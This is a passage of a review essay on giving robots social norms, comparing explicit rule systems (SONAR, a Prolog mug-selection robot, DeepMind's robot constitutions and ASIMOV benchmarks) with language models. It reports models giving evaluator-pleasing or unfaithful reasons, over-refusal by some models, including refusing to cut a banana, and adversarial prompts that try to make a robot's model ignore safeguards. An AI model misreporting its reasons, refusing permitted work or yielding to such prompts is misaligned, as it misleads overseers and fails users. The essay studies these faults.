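The objection is that a robot should tell people which norm determined its action, but a language model's explanation is more generated text, which may name a norm that played no part. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, from Scheutz's laboratory, contrasts an agent with explicit norms, which can cite them to justify what it did even if they conflicted, with an agent that has only learned which action to choose. The second agent has no representation of the conflict, so it can't give a genuine explanation.

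Researchers have largely not tested whether the reasons language models give for their moral judgments are the real ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 33 of them, researchers asked models to justify their judgments, but none investigated whether the judgments rested on those justifications. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training models to match users' beliefs has led them to favor answers that appeal to evaluators over truthful ones. A model trained this way might give the reason people like best instead of the one behind its judgment.

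A designer can rerun the scene with Anna awake, but this doesn't always reveal the real reason. If the robot had two sufficient reasons not to vacuum, that Anna was asleep and that it was late, removing only one changes nothing. The designer has to try all four combinations. If the robot vacuums only when Anna is awake and it is early, either reason is enough to stop it. Five possible reasons give 32 combinations, so this method is practical for investigating a complaint but not for checking every explanation.

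An explicit system has the advantage that it can record which norm it applied. The record is less helpful when the robot made its mistake before applying the norm. In the café example, "I cleared the cup because the customer had left" correctly identifies the norm that led to the spilled coffee, but doesn't explain why the robot thought the customer had left.

### The spirit of a norm

In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped on a curb ramp to wait for the traffic light and blocked a wheelchair user trying to cross the street. Waiting for the light was the right rule, but the robot followed it in a way that defeated its purpose. The robot missed what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of a norm, "what it is about a norm that is most important to uphold". A shopper who brings twelve crates of bottles to a checkout for twelve items or fewer also misses the spirit of the rule.

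Their argument runs as follows:

1. A norm's purpose, which people often leave unstated, determines how it applies in situations nobody foresaw.
2. Examples of behavior that people praised or punished don't include that purpose.
3. Adding conditions to a written rule doesn't capture it either, because there will always be further exceptions.
4. So neither data nor rigid rules are enough for a robot to act in the spirit of a norm.

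In one of their examples, an ambulance crew enters a library to help someone. The crew may talk, and people in the library and the neighboring bookstore should get out of the way, but an electrician making a critical repair in the utility room should carry on. People must make way wherever the activity is less urgent than the emergency, and those places don't share any visible feature.

Arnold and Scheutz also consider training on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of actions. They ask whether teaching a robot what "wait for your turn" means would take a hundred comparisons, a thousand or more. Comparisons also reveal little when the two actions are equally bad or when the people judging them disagree.

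They propose that a robot learn in four stages, which could overlap:

- to recognize the kind of situation it is in, such as someone asking for directions;
- to represent the norms for that situation explicitly;
- to select norms that it can follow together when some conflict;
- to find the action that best achieves its goal within those norms.

A robot that learned this way would normally give directions when asked, but not to a fleeing robber. In 2023, the researchers themselves said that only the last stage had been solved.

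The claim that written rules can't capture a norm's purpose is well supported. NormBank's entry on smoking in a limousine has four conditions but doesn't cover stopping at a gas pump. The claim about data is weaker than it looks, because language models learn from much more than praise and punishment, including people's explanations of what rules are for. A current model would very probably identify the problem with the twelve crates.

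Models do not always act on a norm's purpose. Kimi K3, for example, kept the ceremony rice cakes from Emma even after her grandmother had said that everyone could share them. Lazar reports a similar fault in a study of how models respond when people ask for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusing was reasonable, while Grok helped with almost everything, including many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better. Lazar attributes the fault to how developers train the models rather than to a lack of ability, which would make it easier to fix. However, these were requests for advice, and a robot must also notice the relevant facts around it, such as a wheelchair.

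### Language models as scarecrows

Researchers who share these worries can still use a language model in experiments, as a temporary stand-in for one component while they study another. Williams and colleagues compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls a robot component that the researchers haven't built yet. They call such a language model a scarecrow, after the character in *The Wizard of Oz* who has no brain.

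Their example is DIARC, a robot control system used in much of Scheutz's work. Before a student can use it to study moral reasoning, for example, somebody has to write rules that translate English sentences into logic. A short prompt to ChatGPT can do the translation instead. If a language model were the best available tool for the job and met all the researchers' needs, it would be a proper solution rather than a scarecrow.

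The risk depends on which component the model replaces. A model that turns instructions into logic has little opportunity to insult anyone, while one that writes the robot's speech may repeat stereotypes or invent facts. Williams and colleagues recommend that researchers report:

- the exact model and version, the prompts and any further training;
- which component the model replaces, why they didn't build that component, and how this changes the robot's behavior;
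- the ethical risks of this particular use, and what they did to reduce them;
- whether the model is a stand-in or a lasting solution, and what it would take to replace or validate it.

In their 2026 guidelines, Matuszek and colleagues also ask researchers to report how they evaluated the model and whether they tested it separately from the rest of the robot. They consider what engineers, users, buyers, regulators and other researchers need to know. Their example of a good report describes an invented study in which a robot helps people assemble a toy. They give the full prompt, the dates of the queries and even the electricity used, but say that nobody assessed the model separately. Such a report wouldn't be enough for a model that supplies norms, because if the robot were rude, readers couldn't tell whether the model had supplied a bad norm or another component had failed to carry out a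 good one.

The guidelines also leave out bystanders. This is a serious gap for social norms, because the person a robot disturbs is often someone who gave it no instructions, such as a flatmate asleep on the sofa.

The proposal works best when a better component exists or is being developed. DIARC already has rules for parsing English, so researchers can switch back to them from a language model. A language model that supplies norms would substitute for a complete explicit norm system, which nobody has managed to build, so it might never be replaced.

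### Performance and competence

The defenders' most impressive evidence is that models closely match human judgments. May and his co-authors draw a distinction that helps to interpret this evidence. As UAB Reporter explains, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For instance, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account. Its answer should not change with the day of the week, which is morally irrelevant.

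An invented example shows how a test can miss the difference. Two models judge whether a robot may vacuum the living room.

| Scene | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asleep, Monday | No | No | No |
| Anna awake, Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anna asleep, Tuesday | No | No | Yes |
| Anna awake, Monday | Yes | Yes | No |

If the test includes only the scenes in the top two rows, both models score 100%. With all four rows, model B scores 50%, because its answers depend only on the day. High agreement with people therefore shows competence only if the test varies the relevant and irrelevant details separately. The surveys of everyday behavior varied behaviors and places, which rules out the simplest shortcuts, but not who was present or what those people were doing. Kim and colleagues' reversed rules are closer to what May and his co-authors want, because they changed a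 relevant detail and the models' behavior changed with it.

Matching human verdicts also can't show that the verdicts are good. A model that perfectly predicted the judgments of prejudiced hotel staff would reproduce their prejudice. Olson argues that a system that learns norms only from what people say and do has to "get lucky with ethical inputs", and proposes building in some basic moral norms as guard rails.

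May doesn't believe that current models have moral competence. Lazar thinks that models already have much of it, or soon could, for cases described in text. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions.

Lazar's evidence is about reasoning as well as verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, compared people's and models' analyses of twelve cases. Judges who didn't know which were which rated the models' analyses at least as highly. When the researchers added irrelevant details, the models tended to do worse compared with people. A later test with 1,000 cases found that models picked out much the same morally relevant features with or without distractions. But this test compared each model with itself,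 so a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would still have looked reliable.

Defenders of language models can fairly reply that competence, as May and his co-authors define it, can be measured with more varied tests, without looking inside the model. Explicit systems should take the same tests. A robot with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room" responds to a relevant fact, its location, because somebody wrote that condition into the norm. But it may also stay quiet when the patient is choking and a nurse is within earshot.

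Few existing tests are varied enough to settle the dispute. Snoswell and colleagues found that, of the 69 papers they reviewed, 28 tested whether models judged similar or repeated cases consistently, and only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. Nearly all the papers presented cases with the morally relevant details already picked out. A robot has to find those details itself, usually through a camera, and only five of the papers used anything other than text.

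## Systems that combine written norms with a language model

Designers can avoid some of these objections by keeping a robot's norms in a written list and using a language model for work that lists do badly, such as interpreting a scene or holding a conversation. They can divide the labor in several ways:

- The model proposes norms, and a program based on logic applies them. The imagined childcare robot Rosie works roughly like this, since it stores the norms it gets from a model.
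- People write the norms, and the model works out what they require. Planners that received a family's rules for the Lunar New Year worked this way, and stating the norms also helped in SNIC and NormAct.
- The model handles perception or conversation, and explicit norms filter what the robot may do.

GRACE, which corrects a model's ratings with people's explanations, also combines human and model judgments, but it stores no written norms.

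### SONAR: explicit norms around a chatbot

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a control system in which language models handle only the dialogue. The rest of the robot's social behavior comes from rules that the researchers wrote. The system is built around a belief-desire-intention program, a common design for software agents. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, desires are goals, and intentions are the plans the program has begun to carry out.

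When a visitor comes in, SONAR goes through these steps:

1. Separate programs process images, sound and the robot's posture. Every 0.2 seconds, another program collects the results, such as that a face is visible two meters away.
2. Rules turn the measurements into a social interpretation. A medium distance, for example, means that the situation is very likely social, while a low distance suggests a personal one.
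3. The central program updates its beliefs and checks which norms apply. Each norm has the form ⟨s, z, t⟩, where s is the condition, z marks an obligation or a prohibition, and t is the goal or action concerned. One norm obliges the robot to greet anyone at a social distance whom it hasn't greeted yet. Another prohibits it from raising any topic before the greeting.
4. The program chooses a plan that fits the active norms, such as asking the visitor's name.
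5. The language model writes a sentence if the plan needs one, and more rules set the volume, speed and tone of the robot's voice.

Some of these rules use fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to several categories. This suits social norms because there is no exact distance at which "low" becomes "medium". In one of the paper's examples, two meters is low to a degree of 0.8 and medium to a degree of 0.2. Under SONAR's rules, the robot should speak at a low volume in personal situations and a medium volume in social ones. If low means 30 decibels and medium means 60, a weighted average gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 decibels. SONAR's calculation is more complicated but blends the rules in a similar way, so the robot's voice gets gradually louder as the visitor steps back.

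In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked twice with Nao, a small humanoid robot. In one conversation it ran SONAR with all its norms, and in the other it was a plain chatbot that only replied to what people said. Both versions used DialoGPT, an early model trained on Reddit conversations. The table shows how the version with norms performed on five tasks. Success is the share of participants with whom the robot did the right thing when the task began. Accuracy also falls if the robot did it at the wrong time.

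| What the participant did | What the robot should do | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeted the robot | Ask for their name and about their day | 96% | 96% |
| Put on a captain's hat | Salute and say "Sir" | 100% | 69% |
| Told a secret | Reassure them | 72% | 68% |
| Showed interest in an object | Start talking about it | 52% | 26% |
| Said goodbye | Check that they are leaving, then end the conversation | 64% | 57% |

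A sensible norm can fail when its condition is too broad. The robot was supposed to be deferential to a captain, but the rule for recognizing one required only that a captain's hat be visible. Eleven times, the robot became deferential too early because it had seen the hat on the table. The robot responded correctly to 18 of the 20 participants who told a secret. Five others never told one, so the overall result for secrets understates how well the robot did.

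Participants rated the version with norms significantly higher on 21 of 65 questions, including whether its behavior was appropriate and considerate. Chance alone would produce about three such results. However, unlike the version with norms, the plain chatbot didn't start conversations or follow people's gaze, so the ratings don't show how much the norms contributed. The abstract reports higher trust in the robot with norms. In the detailed results, people were more willing to follow its advice, but trust did not differ significantly. Applying all the rules added only about 0.3 seconds to the average reply.

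SONAR's norms cover when and how the robot speaks more than what it says. When it speaks to a captain, the robot removes contractions from the model's sentence and adds "Sir", but none of the published rules checks whether the sentence is insulting or reveals someone's secret. A better language model would write fewer such sentences, but the norms still wouldn't catch the remaining ones.

SONAR can also learn what the words in its rules mean in a particular society. For example, it records the distances people keep and shifts its definition of "medium" toward their average. In simulations, its errors fell quickly once it had ten examples of a type of situation, even when it misinterpreted a fifth of the situations. This was an easy test, because the simulated people followed the same rules the robot already had, so it only had to learn the numbers. The researchers left this learning out of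 the trial with people.

### A robot that chooses the right mug

In *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz use explicit norms to filter the possible meanings of a request. Their 2024 system is part of DIARC, the control system from Scheutz's laboratory, and interprets requests without a large language model. When someone says "Bring the mug", a parser turns the sentence into a logical form, an instruction to fetch an object that is a mug. The next component lists every mug the robot knows about. A Prolog program then checks each mug against the norms and rules out any the robot shouldn't bring.

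Each norm specifies an action, an object, a setting and a context. The norm against serving with dirty items applies if a mug is dirty, the action is something like bringing or pouring, the setting is a dining room and the context is serving. If the context changes to cleaning, this norm no longer applies, and another selects the dirty mug. The rules cover 20 such configurations.

In one test scene, two norms conflict. Two mugs of hot coffee belong to the speaker, and one is close to the edge of the table. The robot normally mustn't touch other people's things, but the researchers added an exception for objects in danger, so "move the mug" refers to the one near the edge. The exception is part of the rule about touching, so a designer would have to add a similar one to every other rule that danger should override. Giving each norm a deontic force would avoid this, and Abrams and colleagues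 plan to add such weights.

To check that people use norms this way, the researchers showed 54 participants pictures of five scenes and asked them to click on the mug that a sentence referred to. In a café, 98% expected Bob to take his own mug, but 89% expected him to grab Adam's if Adam was about to knock it off the table. When a waiter was going to pick up a mug, 96% chose the empty one. In a kitchen, 81% chose a dirty mug for someone cleaning up, and 89% chose a clean one for someone cooking. Agreement was much higher than in SNIC, probably because these scenes were simpler.

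The researchers compared their system with GPT-3 on only three written scenes. GPT-3 correctly chose the clean mug for serving, but it also chose the clean one for cleaning up, and it didn't choose the mug that was about to fall. This is weak evidence for using logic instead of a language model. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the researchers had written their rules with these scenes in mind. A robot then chose suitable mugs for cleaning, cooking, serving and a person drinking coffee, but the researchers had told it the context in advance.

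One suggestion is to use a language model to infer what a speaker means and then check the inference against the rules. Another is to use the model to translate norms into logic for people to approve. Either approach could save labor, but the rules would still depend on accurate labels such as "dirty" and "cleaning".

### Robot constitutions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, have models both write the rules and apply them. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a designer puts at the start of a model's prompt. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, produced constitutions as follows:

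1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a risky change to each, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
2. The vision-language model wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules against the bad instructions. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."
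3. A merging program went through the rules and added each one to the constitution only if it was new and didn't create an ethical conflict.
4. A language model imagined cases in which a rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule to cover them. For example, Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being could stop a robot from performing surgery, so the amended law tells it to minimize harm.

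The researchers say that people should review and edit a constitution before anyone uses it. The model that applies it receives the constitution, a picture, the context and an instruction. It outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution, along with a reason, the number of the relevant rule and a better instruction.

The ASIMOV benchmark compares these answers with people's judgments of which instructions are undesirable. Its questions come from the altered pictures, from reports of injuries treated in US hospitals, and from dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The benchmark therefore mostly tests safety, although the generated constitutions also include social norms, such as respecting other people's privacy and property.

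The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's. In the adversarial condition, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The Three Laws, amended up to ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
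| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended up to five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended up to ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two conditions. In normal use, the constitution with this score did only four points better than no constitution. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

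The short constitution about a good person did best of these in normal use but much worse in the adversarial condition. It relies on the model's own idea of goodness, which the adversarial prompt reverses. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" is harder to reverse in this way. Detailed rules therefore seem most useful when a designer can't rely on the model's judgment.

Amendments greatly improved the 32 rules but made Asimov's laws worse, so designers should test each revision. Sermanet and colleagues also found that amended rules tended to become general and repetitive. They left detecting and resolving conflicts between rules to future work.

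A constitution was also tried in live video calls, where the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. But on another occasion it objected to cutting a banana, because it counted the banana as a fragile item.

A constitution may also matter less than having a second model check the first one's commands. In a test with seven dangerous driving commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, the checking model caught all seven with several of the constitutions. It also did so without a constitution when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned against manipulation. The researchers propose a separate "safety brain" to check every command, but they haven't built the complete system.

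### Later versions of ASIMOV

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which includes a test of whether models can apply written limits to a picture. For example, a model might read that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms and then have to point to the objects the robot can safely lift. Models from 2025 pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best of them were much better at identifying risks in written scenes, averaging 92.3%.

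Jindal and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped, and that training models to reason about the robot's limits helped further. These limits are physical, but norms about other people's belongings raise the same difficulty, because the model first has to work out who owns an object, such as a mug on a table.

Google DeepMind has since released more ASIMOV benchmarks, including two that focus more on safety than on manners. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which concerns attempts to trick a robot's model into ignoring its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, reports that a task is impossible or asks a person for help.

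### Principles from a road-crossing game

Researchers can also derive written norms from how people behave. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross first without colliding. After comparing good and bad rounds among 3,456, they identified three principles:

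- it should be clear early on who will go first;
- one player should press on while the other gives way;
- the player with the better starting position and speed should usually go first.

They measured the second principle with an angle for each player, from 0° for someone who cares only about their own score to 90° for someone who cares only about the other player's. In the best rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. A lower total means both players are racing, and a higher total means both are holding back.

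The researchers then added the principles to the prompts of five language models, which responded to recorded human moves. When the prompt only instructed the models to prioritize avoiding collisions, they yielded too often. With the three principles, three of the models had a lower estimated risk of collision than people and went first about as often. A written norm evidently works better here if it also specifies when the model should not yield.

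Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to follow the principles. When these programs played with people, they scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than two people playing together. As with the restraining bolts, though, changing a principle would presumably mean retraining the programs.

### One request and four ways to fail

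Suppose a household robot has a written list of norms, a vision-language model that describes the scene, and a program that rejects any action that would break a norm. A guest has arrived, and Anna asks the robot to bring a mug. The model should report which mugs are clean, who owns them, and that Anna is serving a guest. The program then loads the norms for serving, rejects dirty mugs and mugs that belong to other people, and sends the robot for a clean shared one. The table shows how this could go wrong.

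| Failure | Example | Result | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing norm | Nobody wrote down that Grandfather's old mug is only for display | The robot brings Grandfather's mug | Add the norm, or have a model suggest norms for unusual objects |
| Wrong context | The model sees a sponge and reports that Anna is washing up | The robot brings a dirty mug | Make the condition more specific, or ask Anna |
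| Conflict without a ranking | The only clean mug belongs to Ben, a flatmate | The program rejects every mug | Give each norm a force, or plan another action |
| Misread rule | A model counts every mug as too fragile to carry | The robot refuses | Reword the rule and test it on ordinary objects |

Two of these failures closely resemble real ones. SONAR mistook a hat on a table for a captain, and the constitution's model wouldn't allow a banana to be cut. Small error rates also compound. If a request has to pass four steps that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the robot gets it right only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

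The conflict over Ben's mug shows why the filter needs a capable planner. The best solution is to wash a shared mug, but a filter can only reject actions, so another component has to propose this. A language model could easily do so, and the program could then check the new plan against the norms.

Dividing the work also makes errors easier to trace. If the robot brings a dirty mug and its records show "washing up", the designer knows the norms didn't cause the error. Errors are harder to trace with a constitution, because the rule the model cites may not be the real reason for its answer.

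### What remains of the explicit program

These systems keep much of what Malle and Scheutz wanted from a norm system, but in different forms.

| | SONAR | Mug-choosing robot | Robot constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable norms | 29 norms and rules | Rules in Prolog | Rules in ordinary language |
| Context conditions | Beliefs that the program checks | Setting and context, given in advance | Words that a model interprets |
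| Priorities | A fixed order for types of behavior | An exception for danger | Stated in some rules, with other conflicts unresolved |
| Justification | The rule that the program applied | The rule that the program applied | A reason and rule number written by a model |
| Source of the norms | Researchers | Researchers | Mostly models, with human review |

None of the three systems gives each norm a number for its force or records how many people follow it, although Malle and colleagues included both in their design. Without a record of how many people follow a norm, the robot can't tell a rule that everyone accepts from one that only its author accepts.

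Designers also no longer expect to write every norm by hand. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad wrote all of SONAR's rules themselves, but say that doing this for every situation is "clearly not feasible". Sermanet and colleagues generate rules automatically and rely on the model's common sense in situations the rules don't cover. They still want people to adapt each set of rules, or constitution, to its setting. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit a healthcare facility.

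Somebody has to read the rules to find such problems, and the constitution with the highest average score is about as long as a short novel. A 32-rule constitution based on science fiction scored 82.3%, two points lower, but it is one twenty-fourth as long, and a family could read it in 15 minutes.
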